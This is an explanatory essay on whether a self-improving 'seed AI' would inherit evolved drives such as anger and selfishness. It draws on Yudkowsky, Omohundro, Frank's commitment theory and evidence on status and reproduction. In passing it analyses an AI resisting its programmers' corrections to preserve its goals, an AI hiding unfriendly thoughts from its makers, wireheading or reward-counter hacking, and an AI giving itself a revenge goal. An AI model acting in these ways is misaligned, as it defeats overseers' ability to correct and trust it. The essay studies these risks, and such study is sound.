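# Must a seed AI be human-like? Evolved drives, competition and the design of artificial minds

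## What is a seed AI, and what would make one human-like?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence whose makers intend it to understand and improve its own design, so that each version helps to make the next. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who in 2001 worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). In stories, such machines often resent their makers or want to rule them. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued that these motives belong to creatures with our evolutionary history, and that a mind built from scratch could lack them. Judging that claim requires separating several different meanings of "human-like".

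The glossary of the 2001 work gives a seed AI three properties: self-understanding, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. An earlier notice by Yudkowsky, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, required only that the system be able to understand and rewrite its own source code. Recursive self-improvement is more demanding than self-improvement alone. A program that tunes its own settings improves itself, but its tuning routine does not get better. In recursive self-improvement, the changes also make the system better at improving itself, so the gains can compound.

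Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, added that self-improvement does not avoid the problem of creating general intelligence, the ability to learn many kinds of task without a special instinct for each. Self-improvement helps only once the system has some intelligence to apply. At first, a seed AI would work on small parts of itself, and the programmers would supply clear measures of success. Recursive self-improvement proper would start when the AI understood how the parts fit together. How far the process could go is an open question. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the kinds of self-improving software and analysed the limits that computation places on them.

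### Why the first motives matter

In an example from Yudkowsky, the programmers of a mature seed AI replace one of its sorting routines with a slower one. The AI switches back to the fast routine as soon as it notices, because speed helps with whatever else it is trying to do. If the programmers delete the fast routine, the AI writes another. A self-modifying mind eventually removes any feature that its current goals give it no reason to keep.

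An AI that considers rewriting its goals applies the same test. It predicts what it would do afterwards and scores that prediction by the goals it has now. A system that wants to help people foresees that weakening this goal would lead it to help them less, so it leaves the goal alone. By the same reasoning, a system that wants something else has grounds to refuse its programmers' corrections. This is why Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to impose prohibitions on an unwilling machine, and wrote that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI."

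Yudkowsky limited this argument to a system advanced enough to read and change its own goals. A young AI may have many inconsistencies without noticing them, and not every early mistake becomes permanent. He wanted an AI that treats its goals as possibly wrong or incomplete, and so takes a programmer's correction as information about what the goals should have been. An AI that treats its goals as correct by definition has a motive to resist correction. So at the start, it may be less important to get the list of goals right than to make the AI willing to have the list revised. The stakes also depend on how fast the AI improves. In 2001 he thought it would most likely rise to superhuman ability extremely rapidly, which would potentially give the first such AI nearly absolute physical power. A slower rise would give people more chances to spot and repair a bad motive.

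### Thinking, behaving and wanting

A machine might be human-like in the way it thinks, but it doesn't have to think like a human to behave like one. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played strong chess, which people had until then associated with human minds. It chose its moves through a brute-force search of enormous numbers of positions, whereas a grandmaster looks at a few and thinks in plans.

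Having human-like wants is different from behaving or reasoning like a human. An actor can play a furious king without being angry, and a program can produce an angry letter whether or not anything in it corresponds to anger. A machine could also reason by methods no human has ever used and still want to be admired. The dispute about seed AI is about wants, specifically whether such a system would care about its own rank, take offence and put itself first.

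A system's motives matter because people can watch its behaviour only in situations that have already come up, and what it does in a new situation, or with far more power, depends on what it is after. One could object that only behaviour matters, since a motive that never shows harms nobody. Yudkowsky partly agreed, using "Friendly" for actions that a person would roughly call friendly and leaving open what produces them internally.

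### Hunger, and bread for a guest

Two people buy the same kind of bread. One is hungry, and the other has just eaten but is buying it for a friend who is coming to dinner.

Hunger is an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce. It is also an inherited drive, a motive that a creature has because of its evolutionary history and feels as an end in itself. A hungry shopper buys bread because he wants to eat, without calculating how it will affect the number of his descendants. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Yudkowsky quotes, call organisms "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". Natural selection explains why a creature has the drive, but the creature itself need not aim to reproduce.

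The second shopper's wish for bread works differently. Her final goal, the thing she values for its own sake, is her friend's pleasure in the evening. Having bread is an instrumental goal, which she pursues only because it serves the other one. (Yudkowsky's terms are "supergoal" and "subgoal".) In the goal system he sketched, a means borrows all its value from its end, and he gave figures. Say that an outcome is worth 23.75 and its absence 8.94. The outcome then has a net pull of 14.81, and a step with an 83% chance of bringing it about is worth

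0.83 × (23.75 − 8.94) ≈ 12.29.

If the outcome's value later drops to 19, the step's value falls to 8.35 without any further decision. If the friend cancels, the bread no longer serves a purpose.

An inherited drive such as hunger keeps its force when the benefit that once explained it has gone, whereas an instrumental goal should lapse when it stops being useful. A man on a diet may know that the next slice will do him no good and still want it. This difference will matter for machines, because a machine without hunger might still have reasons to get food, as a means to some other goal.

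Real people are more complicated than this example suggests. The second shopper's fondness for her friend presumably has an evolutionary history too, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody can identify a single level of the human mind that holds the final goals. They might be a person's stated principles, emotions, or pleasure and pain. He called this arrangement a "godawful mess". An engineered goal system could be tidier, though nothing guarantees it.

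### The space of possible minds

Two minds can both know that water wets a sponge and fire burns it, yet act differently because one wants the sponge wet and the other wants it burnt. Learning more facts about sponges would not resolve the difference. Yudkowsky uses this example to show that action depends on both beliefs and desires. It also illustrates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. An early version of this idea appears in the 2001 glossary, where Yudkowsky judges that probably no set of purely factual statements could persuade every general intelligence to adopt a particular goal. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones people will build.

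Yudkowsky (2008) maps the space of possible minds in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. All human beings fit into a tiny dot. Around it is a region of minds that may be much smarter than ours but that we would still recognise as people. The next region contains whatever those minds might grow into, and most possible AIs would lie beyond it. On this view, "AIs" is about as coherent a class as "everything that isn't a duck", so asking what AIs will do is a bad question.

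Yudkowsky's 2002 paper uses genetics to explain why humans occupy such a small dot, even though they seem so varied to one another. A complicated organ needs many genes working together. If an eye needed five parts, each with its own gene, and each gene occurred independently in only 20% of the population, the chance of being born with a whole eye would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. Such machinery is useful only where nearly everyone has all of it, so it becomes close to universal within a species, in brains as well as eyes. The differences we notice in our social lives are surface variations on this shared machinery.

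One should be slow to claim that all possible minds do some particular thing, or that none do, because there are so many possible minds. If we consider every mind that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, a claim that all of them do it has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one does has as many chances to be true.

Some of the objections in the comments on the 2008 essay have merit. The essay claims that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia, since those two at least share ATP synthase, an enzyme that has hardly changed in two billion years. Phil Goetz accepted that the space of minds is very large but thought the enzyme was a poor argument for it. *Hamlet* and a restaurant menu share the word "the", but a shared building block is weak evidence of overall similarity. Another reader asked why anyone should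 believe in the space at all. Yudkowsky himself had conceded in 2002 that a theory of minds in general wasn't ready, because two points are too few to draw a curve and we have only one.

There is a further limit, which seems to me more serious than the quarrel about petunias.

Counting possible minds shows how varied they could be, not how likely each kind is to be built. Engineers start from methods they understand and materials they have, rather than picking a design at random from all trillion-bit descriptions, and both might keep them close to the human dot on the map. The map therefore gives good support to the claim that a seed AI *need not* want what humans want, but almost none to the claim that it *will not*.

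The map is useful for exposing anthropomorphism, which here means predicting what another mind will do by imagining what you would do in its place. Yudkowsky traced the habit to evolution. Our ancestors met no intelligent beings except other humans, so the instincts we use for reading minds work on humans, and nothing alerts us when we apply them to something else. People then defend these instincts with conscious argument. He remarked that someone who believes romantic love is the meaning of life will quickly find reasons why every AI must fall in love. People can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that no mind could want something because they can't imagine wanting it themselves.

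### Where a mind gets its motives

If consulting oneself is unreliable, the alternative is to ask what process put the motives there. Four processes are candidates.

Evolution produced human minds. Mutation supplies variants, and the variants that spread are those whose carriers leave more descendants. This process has no foresight. As Yudkowsky stressed, it can't build a complicated mechanism unless each stage is already advantageous, and it can't coordinate several changes that are useful together but harmful separately. Human designers routinely do both.

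Someone might instead copy a human brain. In the method described in the 2001 glossary, a microscopic robot enters the brain, swims up to a neuron, scans it until its outputs are predictable, and takes over its work. The process is then repeated throughout the brain. No one can do this, but a faithful copy would keep the original's drives and memories, perhaps including hunger, even without a stomach. If the copy could edit itself, it would be a seed AI with human motives. Yudkowsky doubted that a human would make the best starting point for a friendly AI.

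In 2001, Yudkowsky assumed explicit design, in which programmers decide what the system should value and build an architecture to hold those values. He expected the AI to learn much of the content of its values, partly by questioning its programmers about hypothetical cases and real decisions. The programmers had to supply a structure that made it want to learn. Under this assumption, the AI would not have a drive such as resentment unless someone put it in.

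Today's leading systems get whatever motives they have from training. A language model first learns to predict human-written text, and further training then adjusts it. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers choose the text and the rewards, and an algorithm adjusts the model's many parameters until its outputs improve. Nobody writes the motives directly, so researchers have to infer any motives from the system's behaviour and from partial inspection of its internals. Training is partly like evolution, because it favours whatever worked, and partly like copying, because its raw material is a record of human thought. The fact that designers didn't plan for a drive is therefore much weaker evidence that the system lacks it than it would be if they had written the system's motives themselves.

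Yudkowsky considered networks of this sort, though not as his main case. *Creating Friendly AI* lists some assumptions that make the problem easier and others that make it harder. One of the easier assumptions is that the AI is a neural network opaque to itself, without the skill to rewrite its own goals. A harder one is that the AI is opaque to its makers, in which case it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. A trained network plausibly has both features, which would make it harder to check than the AI he mostly discussed and, for now, less able to remake itself.

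Scientific American places runaway self-improvement in the future but reports that computers already improve themselves in narrow domains. Coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, can write and revise software unattended for an hour or more. When such tools help to build the next model, they write code, but the company's staff decide what is worth building, and a new round of training produces the successor. This process falls short of a seed AI that understands its own design and rewrites it. In October 2025 OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for a fully automated AI researcher.

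## Why might a designed mind lack selfishness and anger?

Yudkowsky defended his claim about human motives in the fourth chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, mostly through examples. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Human drives such as anger and self-interest are complex adaptations, with many parts that work together.
2. Complex adaptations do not appear in a mind unless some process builds them.
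3. General intelligence does not need these drives. A reasoning system can do their useful work in some other way.
4. So a designed mind lacks them unless someone puts them in.

To support the second premise, he compared anger turning up unplanned in source code to pizzas growing on palm trees. The third premise needs more defence, because if no mind could learn or plan without something like fear or ambition, programmers who built an intelligent mind would have built those drives too, whether they meant to or not. He therefore spent most of the chapter going through human drives one at a time, examining what each does for us and looking for another way to do the same thing.

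### What an AI would have to know before it hit back

A person punched on the nose gets ready to hit back before thinking, as adrenaline flows, the hands close and the stance shifts. Yudkowsky imagined someone punching a young AI that lacked this reflex. At first, the AI would only turn its attention to an unexpected bad event. If it guessed that the event might happen again, it might decide not to stand in that spot next time.

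That plan fails against a person who is aiming, because her fist will follow the AI wherever it stands. To understand this, the AI has to model the attacker as someone who decided to throw the punch, meant it to cause damage and wanted the damage for some further reason. The AI could then try to block the blow, change her decision or remove her motive. Hitting her is still not an obvious move, since it seems only to damage a human, which doesn't serve the AI's goals. In Yudkowsky's telling, the AI might ask whether the punch was necessary, and whether it should be punching itself every so often. Once a programmer had explained that the punch served no good purpose, the AI might ask the attacker to adjust her goals.

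An AI needs still more knowledge to understand that an attack is personal. Yudkowsky switched here to the example of an AI that runs a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory to model congestion. Someone who hates the AI removes one gigabyte. The AI notices a memory shortage that will make its forecasts worse, and might suppose that the person wants more traffic jams. To understand that she hates *the AI*, it needs to know what she counts as "the AI", and that people who hate someone try to frustrate everything that person wants. It could get a hint from chess, where whatever helps one player hurts the other, but it would then have to notice that it and the person who removed its memory are opponents in the same way.

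At this point the AI can think of retaliation but has no reason to retaliate. Suppose it knows about tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. That might suggest hitting back, but the AI must also believe that people who see it do so will expect it to retaliate again, and that people consider the likely response before they hit anyone. It must then weigh the drawbacks, since people who would accept a man returning a punch may want to destroy a machine that does the same. Yudkowsky thought that hitting back would usually be more trouble than it was worth. He added in a footnote that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would deter people equally well and avoid the double standard.

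He did not expect a real seed AI to work all this out from nothing, since it would have read countless accounts of people hitting back. He allowed in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might copy that response straight from human literature, but then it might just as easily strangle the attacker or burst into tears. That footnote matters more now than it did in 2001, because language models are trained on human writing. The example still shows that knowing that people retaliate is different from wanting to retaliate.

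### An urge or a calculation

Yudkowsky summarised the point by saying that for a young AI "retaliation is just another subgoal", like buying bread for a guest. He complained that people kept making the same argument to him. They would grant that the AI had no instinct for some human behaviour, point out that the behaviour was sometimes useful, and conclude that the AI would give itself the instinct because instincts are faster.

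His reply began with the difference in hardware between brains and computers. The brain has around a hundred trillion synapses working at once, but a neuron manages only about 200 steps a second, so in a fight the brain has no time for a long chain of reasoning and needs a response prepared in advance. The processors he had in mind ran at two billion steps a second. A machine that had once worked out why to hit back could retrace the argument in a small fraction of the time it needed to plan the punch. He guessed that an instinct would make the response 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%. But it would also make the AI sometimes strike when striking worked against its present goals, so by the standard of those goals the instinct would do more harm than good.

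Evolution would have given humans an instinct to retaliate even if calculating when to retaliate had been the better design. The instinct is much older than general intelligence, and as far as Yudkowsky knew, genes have never stored abstract knowledge such as "hitting back makes people less likely to hit you".

The hardware comparison fits language models poorly, because they resemble the brain more closely than the program he described. A language model does a huge amount of arithmetic in parallel for each word it writes, and a long chain of reasoning takes noticeable time, so a ready-made response could save far more than 1%. The other half of his reply doesn't depend on processor speed. A response triggered in the wrong circumstances does harm, and a mind that chooses its own design has reason to consider that harm, but a mind whose responses come from training hasn't made that choice.

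### Goals with nobody at the centre

Yudkowsky used "selfishness" to mean any goal system built around the agent's own welfare, not only greed. Human goals have much the same structure from one person to the next, but each person's goals refer to that person. Natural selection produced this arrangement because it acted mainly on individuals, through whether they reproduced. Even our kindness to relatives and trading partners evolved because it tended to benefit the giver or the giver's kin.

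A designer doesn't have to start with selfishness. The goal of reducing traffic jams, or of helping the people nearby, doesn't include the welfare of whoever pursues it. If asked about its own welfare, a young AI with such a goal would answer, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but still find nothing persuasive in it. In this sense, Yudkowsky called a self-centred goal system "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away".

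He distinguished this from self-denial. A saint overcomes selfish wishes, but the AI he described never had any. The difference matters in practice because a selfish mind that could modify itself would have a motive to remove any restraint its programmers had added.

Yudkowsky argued that a mind can reflect on itself without coming to care about itself. He agreed that an AI would form a model of itself and could properly use the word "I". He also agreed that many of its plans would involve improving its own parts, since faster code helps with most things. But he relied on his computer in the same way without valuing it for its own sake. He further argued that if self-reference were enough to produce self-love, a goal system should end up loving the goal system. People instead care about the whole person, which is what reproduces.

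That last argument is consistent with human self-regard having evolved, but it can't rule out something similar arising another way. The first premise is also weaker for selfishness than for anger. Human anger has many coordinated parts, which is a good reason to doubt that it will appear by accident, but valuing oneself could take a single line of code. Yudkowsky recognized this, and warned against proposals to make self-valuation an AI's only final goal, because the AI would then be selfish in the way a bacterium is, without the other instincts that limit human selfishness. For selfishness, then, the argument depends less on complexity than on whether anyone has a reason to write that line, and whether some other process might produce it.

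He wanted selfishness left out even if selfish AIs turned out to be more efficient. He doubted they would, since AIs with shared goals could imitate a market wherever a market worked best. If leaving selfishness out proved to be a mistake, a selfless AI could correct it later, but a selfish AI would be much harder to make selfless.

### Feedback without pain

Yudkowsky identified several functions of human pain. It makes a person less likely to repeat whatever led to it, signals damage, and pulls attention away from everything else. One evolved system performs all of these functions, and it can misfire. Pain may continue long after the sufferer can no longer learn from it or escape it, and it can drive people mad.

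Suppose an AI is walking across a room, gets distracted, and slips on a banana peel. It wanted to reach the other side, so it works out what delayed it. In future it gives more weight to the part of its thinking that produced the idea of watching the floor, and less to whatever distracted it. If it has broken a toe, it reasons that further strain would make walking harder, so it favours the foot until someone can repair it. It can also identify a method that nearly worked and spend time improving it, which pain can't do.

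Some of this correction needs no deliberate effort. The step that was worth 12.29 at an 83% chance of success is worth only about 7.4 if experience cuts that chance to 50%, so the AI becomes less inclined to take it. An ordinary change of belief discourages the step, as a reprimand would. Yudkowsky concluded that pain and pleasure are one of several ways to deliver feedback. His argument doesn't depend on whether a machine that corrected itself like this would feel anything.

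Yudkowsky was replying to people who held that any superintelligence would maximise its own pleasure. In a subtler version of their claim, every goal-seeking system has some internal signal of success, and that signal will end up replacing the goal. This is usually called wireheading, after experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centres ignored food and kept pressing a button that stimulated them. Yudkowsky answered that an AI judging by its present goals would regard becoming blissful and achieving nothing as a malfunction.

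This answer works only if the goal is about the outside world. Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a chess robot with an internal counter of games won. If its goal is to make the counter as high as possible, it can raise the counter without playing chess, but a false count doesn't help it if its goal is to win games. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, hold that the first robot's makers mistakenly thought its final goal was chess, when it was always the counter. Developers can make the same mistake with systems that learn from rewards, even if they never write down a goal.

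### Honest boasting and hidden resentment

Yudkowsky also offered an evolutionary explanation for why people tend to overrate themselves. In his example, four equally able people want to lead a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks, which gives nobody a reason to support him. The second wants to serve the tribe but expects to do about as well as anyone else, so he has little to promise. The third wants the perks and lies about how well she would do, but her neighbours are good at spotting liars. The fourth wants to serve and sincerely but wrongly believes that he would do far better than the others, so he can promise a lot without lying. Over many generations, such contests would select for people who make honest mistakes in their own favour.

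This pressure arises only where there are rivals and allies, chances to lie, and outward signs of belief that are hard to fake. Without it, Yudkowsky argued, an AI is no more likely to bias its beliefs in favour of itself than in favour of a tadpole. He then conceded that faults in a mind may well affect its own internal structures, as wireheading does, more often than its beliefs about tadpoles, but he saw no reason why such faults should be more likely to persist and spread through the system. The remaining claim is about bias that serves the AI's standing with others, and it depends on the assumption that nobody has recreated the social competition that favours such bias.

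Rebellion has a similar explanation. In ancestral tribes, politics helped decide who ate and who found mates. Our ancestors evolved to notice exploitation, resent low rank, and overthrow the chief when they could, usually to take his place. An AI without that history might still do terrible things to people, but Yudkowsky expected that even one bent on exterminating humanity would act without grievance and would not declare that humans had had their time.

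### How the argument reached the public

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own violent primate past. Intelligence helps achieve a goal but doesn't determine what the goal is. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. LeCun and Zador pointed to Asian elephants, which are highly intelligent. The females live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight for rank and access to mates.

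LeCun and Zador agree with Yudkowsky up to this point, but they also wrote flatly that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world, and that even in the worst case "the robots will remain under our command". To get from a missing instinct to these claims, one must also assume that an AI would seek survival or power only if it had an instinct for them, and that people will manage to give it the goals they intended.

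Yudkowsky rejected the second in one of his footnotes. An AI that cares only about traffic flow might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would be an ordinary traffic controller to which it had never occurred that running people over is bad, not a fanatic that ranked traffic above human life or a machine that hated pedestrians. He wrote that his chapter was not meant to show that there was nothing to worry about. He thought films had taught people to worry about the wrong things, such as an AI's resentment, instead of what the AI valued.

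Human Progress quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker as saying that no law of complex systems requires intelligent agents to become "ruthless conquistadors", and that women are a known example of an advanced intelligence without this defect. The example is a joke, but it is also a valid argument against the claim that intelligent agents must become conquerors. It is less useful as a guide to designed minds, since women have the same evolutionary history as men. Human Progress concedes in a footnote that women have a strong instinct for self-preservation and don't let other people rewrite their goals.

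In the same account, Pinker suspects that many who fear AI are projecting their own taste for power. Yudkowsky also blamed projection for bad predictions about AI, but he never treated it as grounds for dismissing the danger. People's motives for fearing AI aren't evidence of what it will do. Pinker accepts that things would be different if superintelligent AIs had to compete in an unsupervised Darwinian tournament. Human Progress makes the same concession, but otherwise expects well-designed systems to have goals that apply only while they are running and that further instructions can override. Like LeCun and Zador's second assumption, this describes what designers should aim for, which they may not achieve.

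### Why a calculating victim gets robbed

All three versions treat anger as something an intelligent agent could do without, but some economists think it serves a purpose that calculation serves badly. This matters for Yudkowsky's third premise, especially his comparison of an instinct with a calculation. He counted speed as the instinct's one advantage and blindness to circumstances as its one drawback, but that blindness can also be an advantage when the aim is to deter someone.

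A farmer's neighbour lets cattle stray into the farmer's wheat. A sensible farmer won't sue, because a lawsuit would cost more than the wheat is worth. The neighbour knows this and lets the cattle wander. A farmer with a temper would sue anyway, and a neighbour who knew about the temper would mend the fence. Prospect gives this example from the work of Robert Frank, an economist who argued that emotions exist partly to solve such problems. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) models tastes that bind people to actions that will look unattractive when the time comes.

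Suppose a thief gains 10 from a theft and the victim loses 10. If the victim then punishes the thief, the thief loses 15 and the victim loses another 2. A victim who starts calculating only after the theft will let it go, because losing 10 is better than losing 12. The thief expects this and steals. But if the victim is known to be vengeful, the thief expects to end up with 10 − 15 = −5 and doesn't steal.

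| The victim | What happens | Thief's result | Victim's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| calculates only after the theft | theft, no punishment | +10 | −10 |
| is vengeful, and the thief knows it | no theft | 0 | 0 |
| is vengeful, and the thief doesn't know it | theft and punishment | −5 | −12 |

The vengeful victim in the second row is willing to lose another 2 to punish a thief, and this deters the theft, so he ends up 10 better off and never has to punish anyone. The third row shows that the temper has to be visible, because a hidden one doesn't deter the thief and adds 2 to the victim's loss. A thief who thinks the victim will punish him with probability *p* expects to gain 10 − 15*p* from stealing, so he holds back only when *p* is above two-thirds.

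Yudkowsky's calculating AI can still have a reason to punish a theft without anger, because it considers future harm. If punishment has more than a 20% chance of preventing another theft, spending 2 to protect 10 is worthwhile. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, makes a similar criticism of Frank's book, arguing that concern for reputation can sometimes do what Frank wants emotion to do. The commitment problem is hardest in one-off encounters that nobody else will hear about.

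On Collins's account of Frank, evolution used anger rather than better foresight because it modified what was already there. Our ancestors gave immediate losses much more weight than future ones, and an emotion that overruled this tendency in certain situations was an available fix. This agrees with Yudkowsky's view that evolution could produce a reflex long before it could produce the reasoning behind it.

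Some experimental evidence suggests that people read anger in this way. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* used an ultimatum game, in which one player offers a split of some money and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. The players making offers saw a written threat along with a film clip of an angry or neutral face. In some cases the threat was to reject anything below 70% of the money, which is hard to believe because carrying it out means losing the smaller share. The angry face raised offers in these cases. It made no difference when the demand was for an even split, which people already found credible. The experiment shows how people respond to an angry face, but not whether anger evolved for this purpose.

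*Emotions as strategic signals* attacks the game theory in Frank's account because it relies on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that a rational agent can adopt a disposition to cooperate and stick to it even when breaking it would pay. Other philosophers have criticised this idea severely. Collins was more troubled by fakes, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. Even if Frank's theory is sound, evolution need not produce avengers. In the model in *Equilibrium Vengeance* (2002), the long-run result is either that vengeful and non-vengeful types coexist and both gain, or that only the non-vengeful survive and the mutual gains disappear.

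### Binding oneself without getting angry

For an AI, the objection is that a machine able to edit its goals could deliberately make itself prone to anger. Omohundro credited this point to Carl Shulman, who had commented on his argument. An AI in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate even to its own detriment, then show the change to its opponent. Its threat would then be credible because it really would want to carry it out. Yudkowsky had written that an AI would almost certainly retaliate only when doing so served its other goals. If Shulman is right, an AI might have a good reason to make retaliation a goal in itself.

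Miller and colleagues argue that changing its goals in this way makes sense for an AI only if it expects the change to serve its old goals, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can see at least part of what it wants. The AI couldn't get the same benefit by keeping its old goals and merely acting vengefully, because other agents respond to the goals themselves. A threat to punish won't deter agents who can see that the AI will have no reason to carry it out.

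Yudkowsky could reply that the thief's confidence that punishment will follow protects the victim in the second row of the table, and that anger is only one source of such confidence. Suppose that an AI chooses a policy before any theft takes place. A visible policy of always punishing yields 0 and a policy of deciding afterwards yields −10, so an AI that simply compares the results will choose the first. If it can bind itself to that policy and prove that it has done so, it gets the full benefit of anger without the emotion. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) give the idea some mathematical support. When the same players meet repeatedly, the threat of later punishment can sustain a wide range of outcomes, including cooperation. They showed that players who can make commitments get the same set of possible payoffs, and the result does not require any emotion. The set also includes poor outcomes,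 so the ability to commit makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The hard part for a calm AI is committing itself to punish theft. *Credible Threats* (2025) says that the economist Thomas Schelling's classic work on deterrence took the power to commit for granted, and tries to ground that power in anger and frustration. The reply on behalf of a calm AI also takes it for granted. Commitment is particularly difficult for a seed AI because it removes any feature that its goals give it no reason to keep. Once a theft has happened, the AI loses 2 by punishing the thief and recovers nothing. If it reconsiders at that moment, it will delete the policy, and a clever thief will expect this. The policy holds only if the AI judges whole policies rather than single acts, or if something outside the AI enforces it. Miller and colleagues mention the dispute over which decision rule a fully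 rational agent would follow, but leave it aside.

An AI that can't bind itself in either of these ways might instead use Shulman's method and make revenge a final goal. It would then have reason to protect that goal like any other, so the desire for revenge could outlast the conflict that made it useful. The AI itself would be the "someone" in the fourth premise who put the drive in, and the drive would be neither evolved nor copied from a human.

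Even where binding works, it removes the anger but not the retaliation, so the thief still pays 15. An advantage of a policy is that its author can exempt accidents, cap the punishment and spare the offender's relatives. The Hatfields did not limit themselves this way in the feud with the McCoys that opens Frank's book. But each exemption also gives a thief an excuse he can try to use.

How much of this would apply to a seed AI depends on the other agents around it. Miller and colleagues concluded that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent anywhere would probably keep its goals, since it would not need to impress anyone. Yudkowsky expected roughly that future in 2001. The case for an artificial temper is stronger if the AI must coexist for a long time with agents about as powerful as itself.

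## Are human aggression and status-seeking products of evolution?

Yudkowsky's first premise is that drives such as anger and self-interest are complex adaptations. This combines two claims, that these drives evolved and that each has many parts working together. Evidence for one does not establish the other. Reading, for instance, is a skill with many coordinated parts, but writing is far too recent for a reading organ to have evolved.

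### How fighting and rank could pay

Suppose two animals meet over food that is worth 10 units of reproductive success. Two peaceful animals share it and get 5 each. A fighter that meets a peaceful animal takes all 10. When two fighters meet, one gains 10 and the other loses 30 through injury, so each averages (10 − 30)/2 = −10.

In what biologists call the hawk–dove game, a lone fighter among peaceful animals gets 10 while its neighbours get 5, so fighting spreads. But if everyone else fights, they average −10 and a lone peaceful animal gets 0, so peacefulness spreads. If a share *p* of the population fights, a fighter expects 10 − 20*p* and a peaceful animal expects 5 − 5*p*. These are equal when *p* is one-third, and the population settles there. An animal that could assess its opponent and fight only when it was likely to win would do better than either. So if selection shaped aggression,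 we should expect it to depend on circumstances, and perhaps to be stronger in some individuals than in others.

Competition for mates can give males more reason to fight, because a male who keeps rivals away from several females may father many offspring. Fighting can also benefit a man by deterring others, as it did for the farmer whose neighbour knew about his temper. High rank can bring benefits even without a fight. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) distinguishes dominance, the ability to harm others, from prestige, the ability to benefit them. People give way to a dominant man to avoid a harmful conflict, and to a prestigious one in the hope of getting something in return. On the paper's account, prestige matters more among humans than among other primates because we depend so much on each other for food and for raising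 children.

The usual explanation of self-interest is simpler. In a group that shares everything, a parent who keeps a little extra for her own children will tend to leave more descendants than her neighbours, and the habit will spread if it is heritable. Some theorists reply that selfless groups might defeat selfish ones in war often enough to reverse this. Richard Wrangham, who studies human evolution at Harvard, doubts it in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (2019), because human groups rarely die out and people constantly move between them. A hunter-gatherer band has about 25 to 50 members, and so many newcomers join it over the years that selection between bands could do little to counter selfishness within them.

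### Rank without descendants

Tooby and Cosmides's point that organisms carry out evolved adaptations rather than directly pursue reproductive success should apply to the drive for rank as it does to hunger. One can check this by looking at cases where a drive no longer brings the reproductive benefit it once did.

*Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a collection of about 15,000 English men's wills from the 16th to the 20th century, in which the richest men left nearly twice as many children as the poorest. After the Industrial Revolution, the relationship between income and number of children generally turned negative across the world, yet people still wanted money. If their goal had been to have descendants, the rich could have spent their money on having more children.

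The case is less clear for men. Von Rueden and Jaeggi cite several studies of modern industrial societies in which richer men still have modestly more children, largely because poorer men are more likely to have none. Contraception is a clearer example, since couples who use it still desire sex but avoid the reproduction that the desire evolved to promote. Similarly, a researcher quoted in UC Santa Barbara's *The Status of Women* says that women do not decide to become influential so that their children will survive, although his team found that the children of high-status women did better in health and other respects.

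### Do men of high rank have more children?

Von Rueden and Jaeggi pooled 288 results on men's status and reproductive success from 46 studies of 33 non-industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine would distort the relationship less. The studies measured status by physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by such things as surviving children, total births and number of wives. The overall correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so status accounted statistically for about 4% of the variation in reproductive success between men. That is a weak link, though a small advantage can add up over many generations if the traits behind it are heritable.

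The corresponding figure for other primates was 0.80. The comparison is a little unfair because the primate results covered only mating success, while the human results also included weaker links, such as the one with children's survival.

The study was designed mainly to test an objection to the evolutionary account. For most of our history people lived by foraging, and many foragers known to anthropologists have little hierarchy. If rank made little difference to reproduction until farming created large inequalities of wealth, there would have been little time for a strong desire for rank to evolve. If this objection is right, the link between rank and reproduction should be weaker among foragers than among other people.

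| Way of life | Number of results | Link between status and reproduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 64 | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.32) |
| Gardening with simple tools | 108 | 0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) |
| Farming with ploughs or similar | 101 | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.34) |
| Herding | 15 | 0.29 (0.10 to 0.44) |

Foragers are similar to the other groups. The intervals are wide enough that there could be a moderate difference, and today's foragers may not live as our ancestors did, but the data do not show the gap we would expect if the objection were right.

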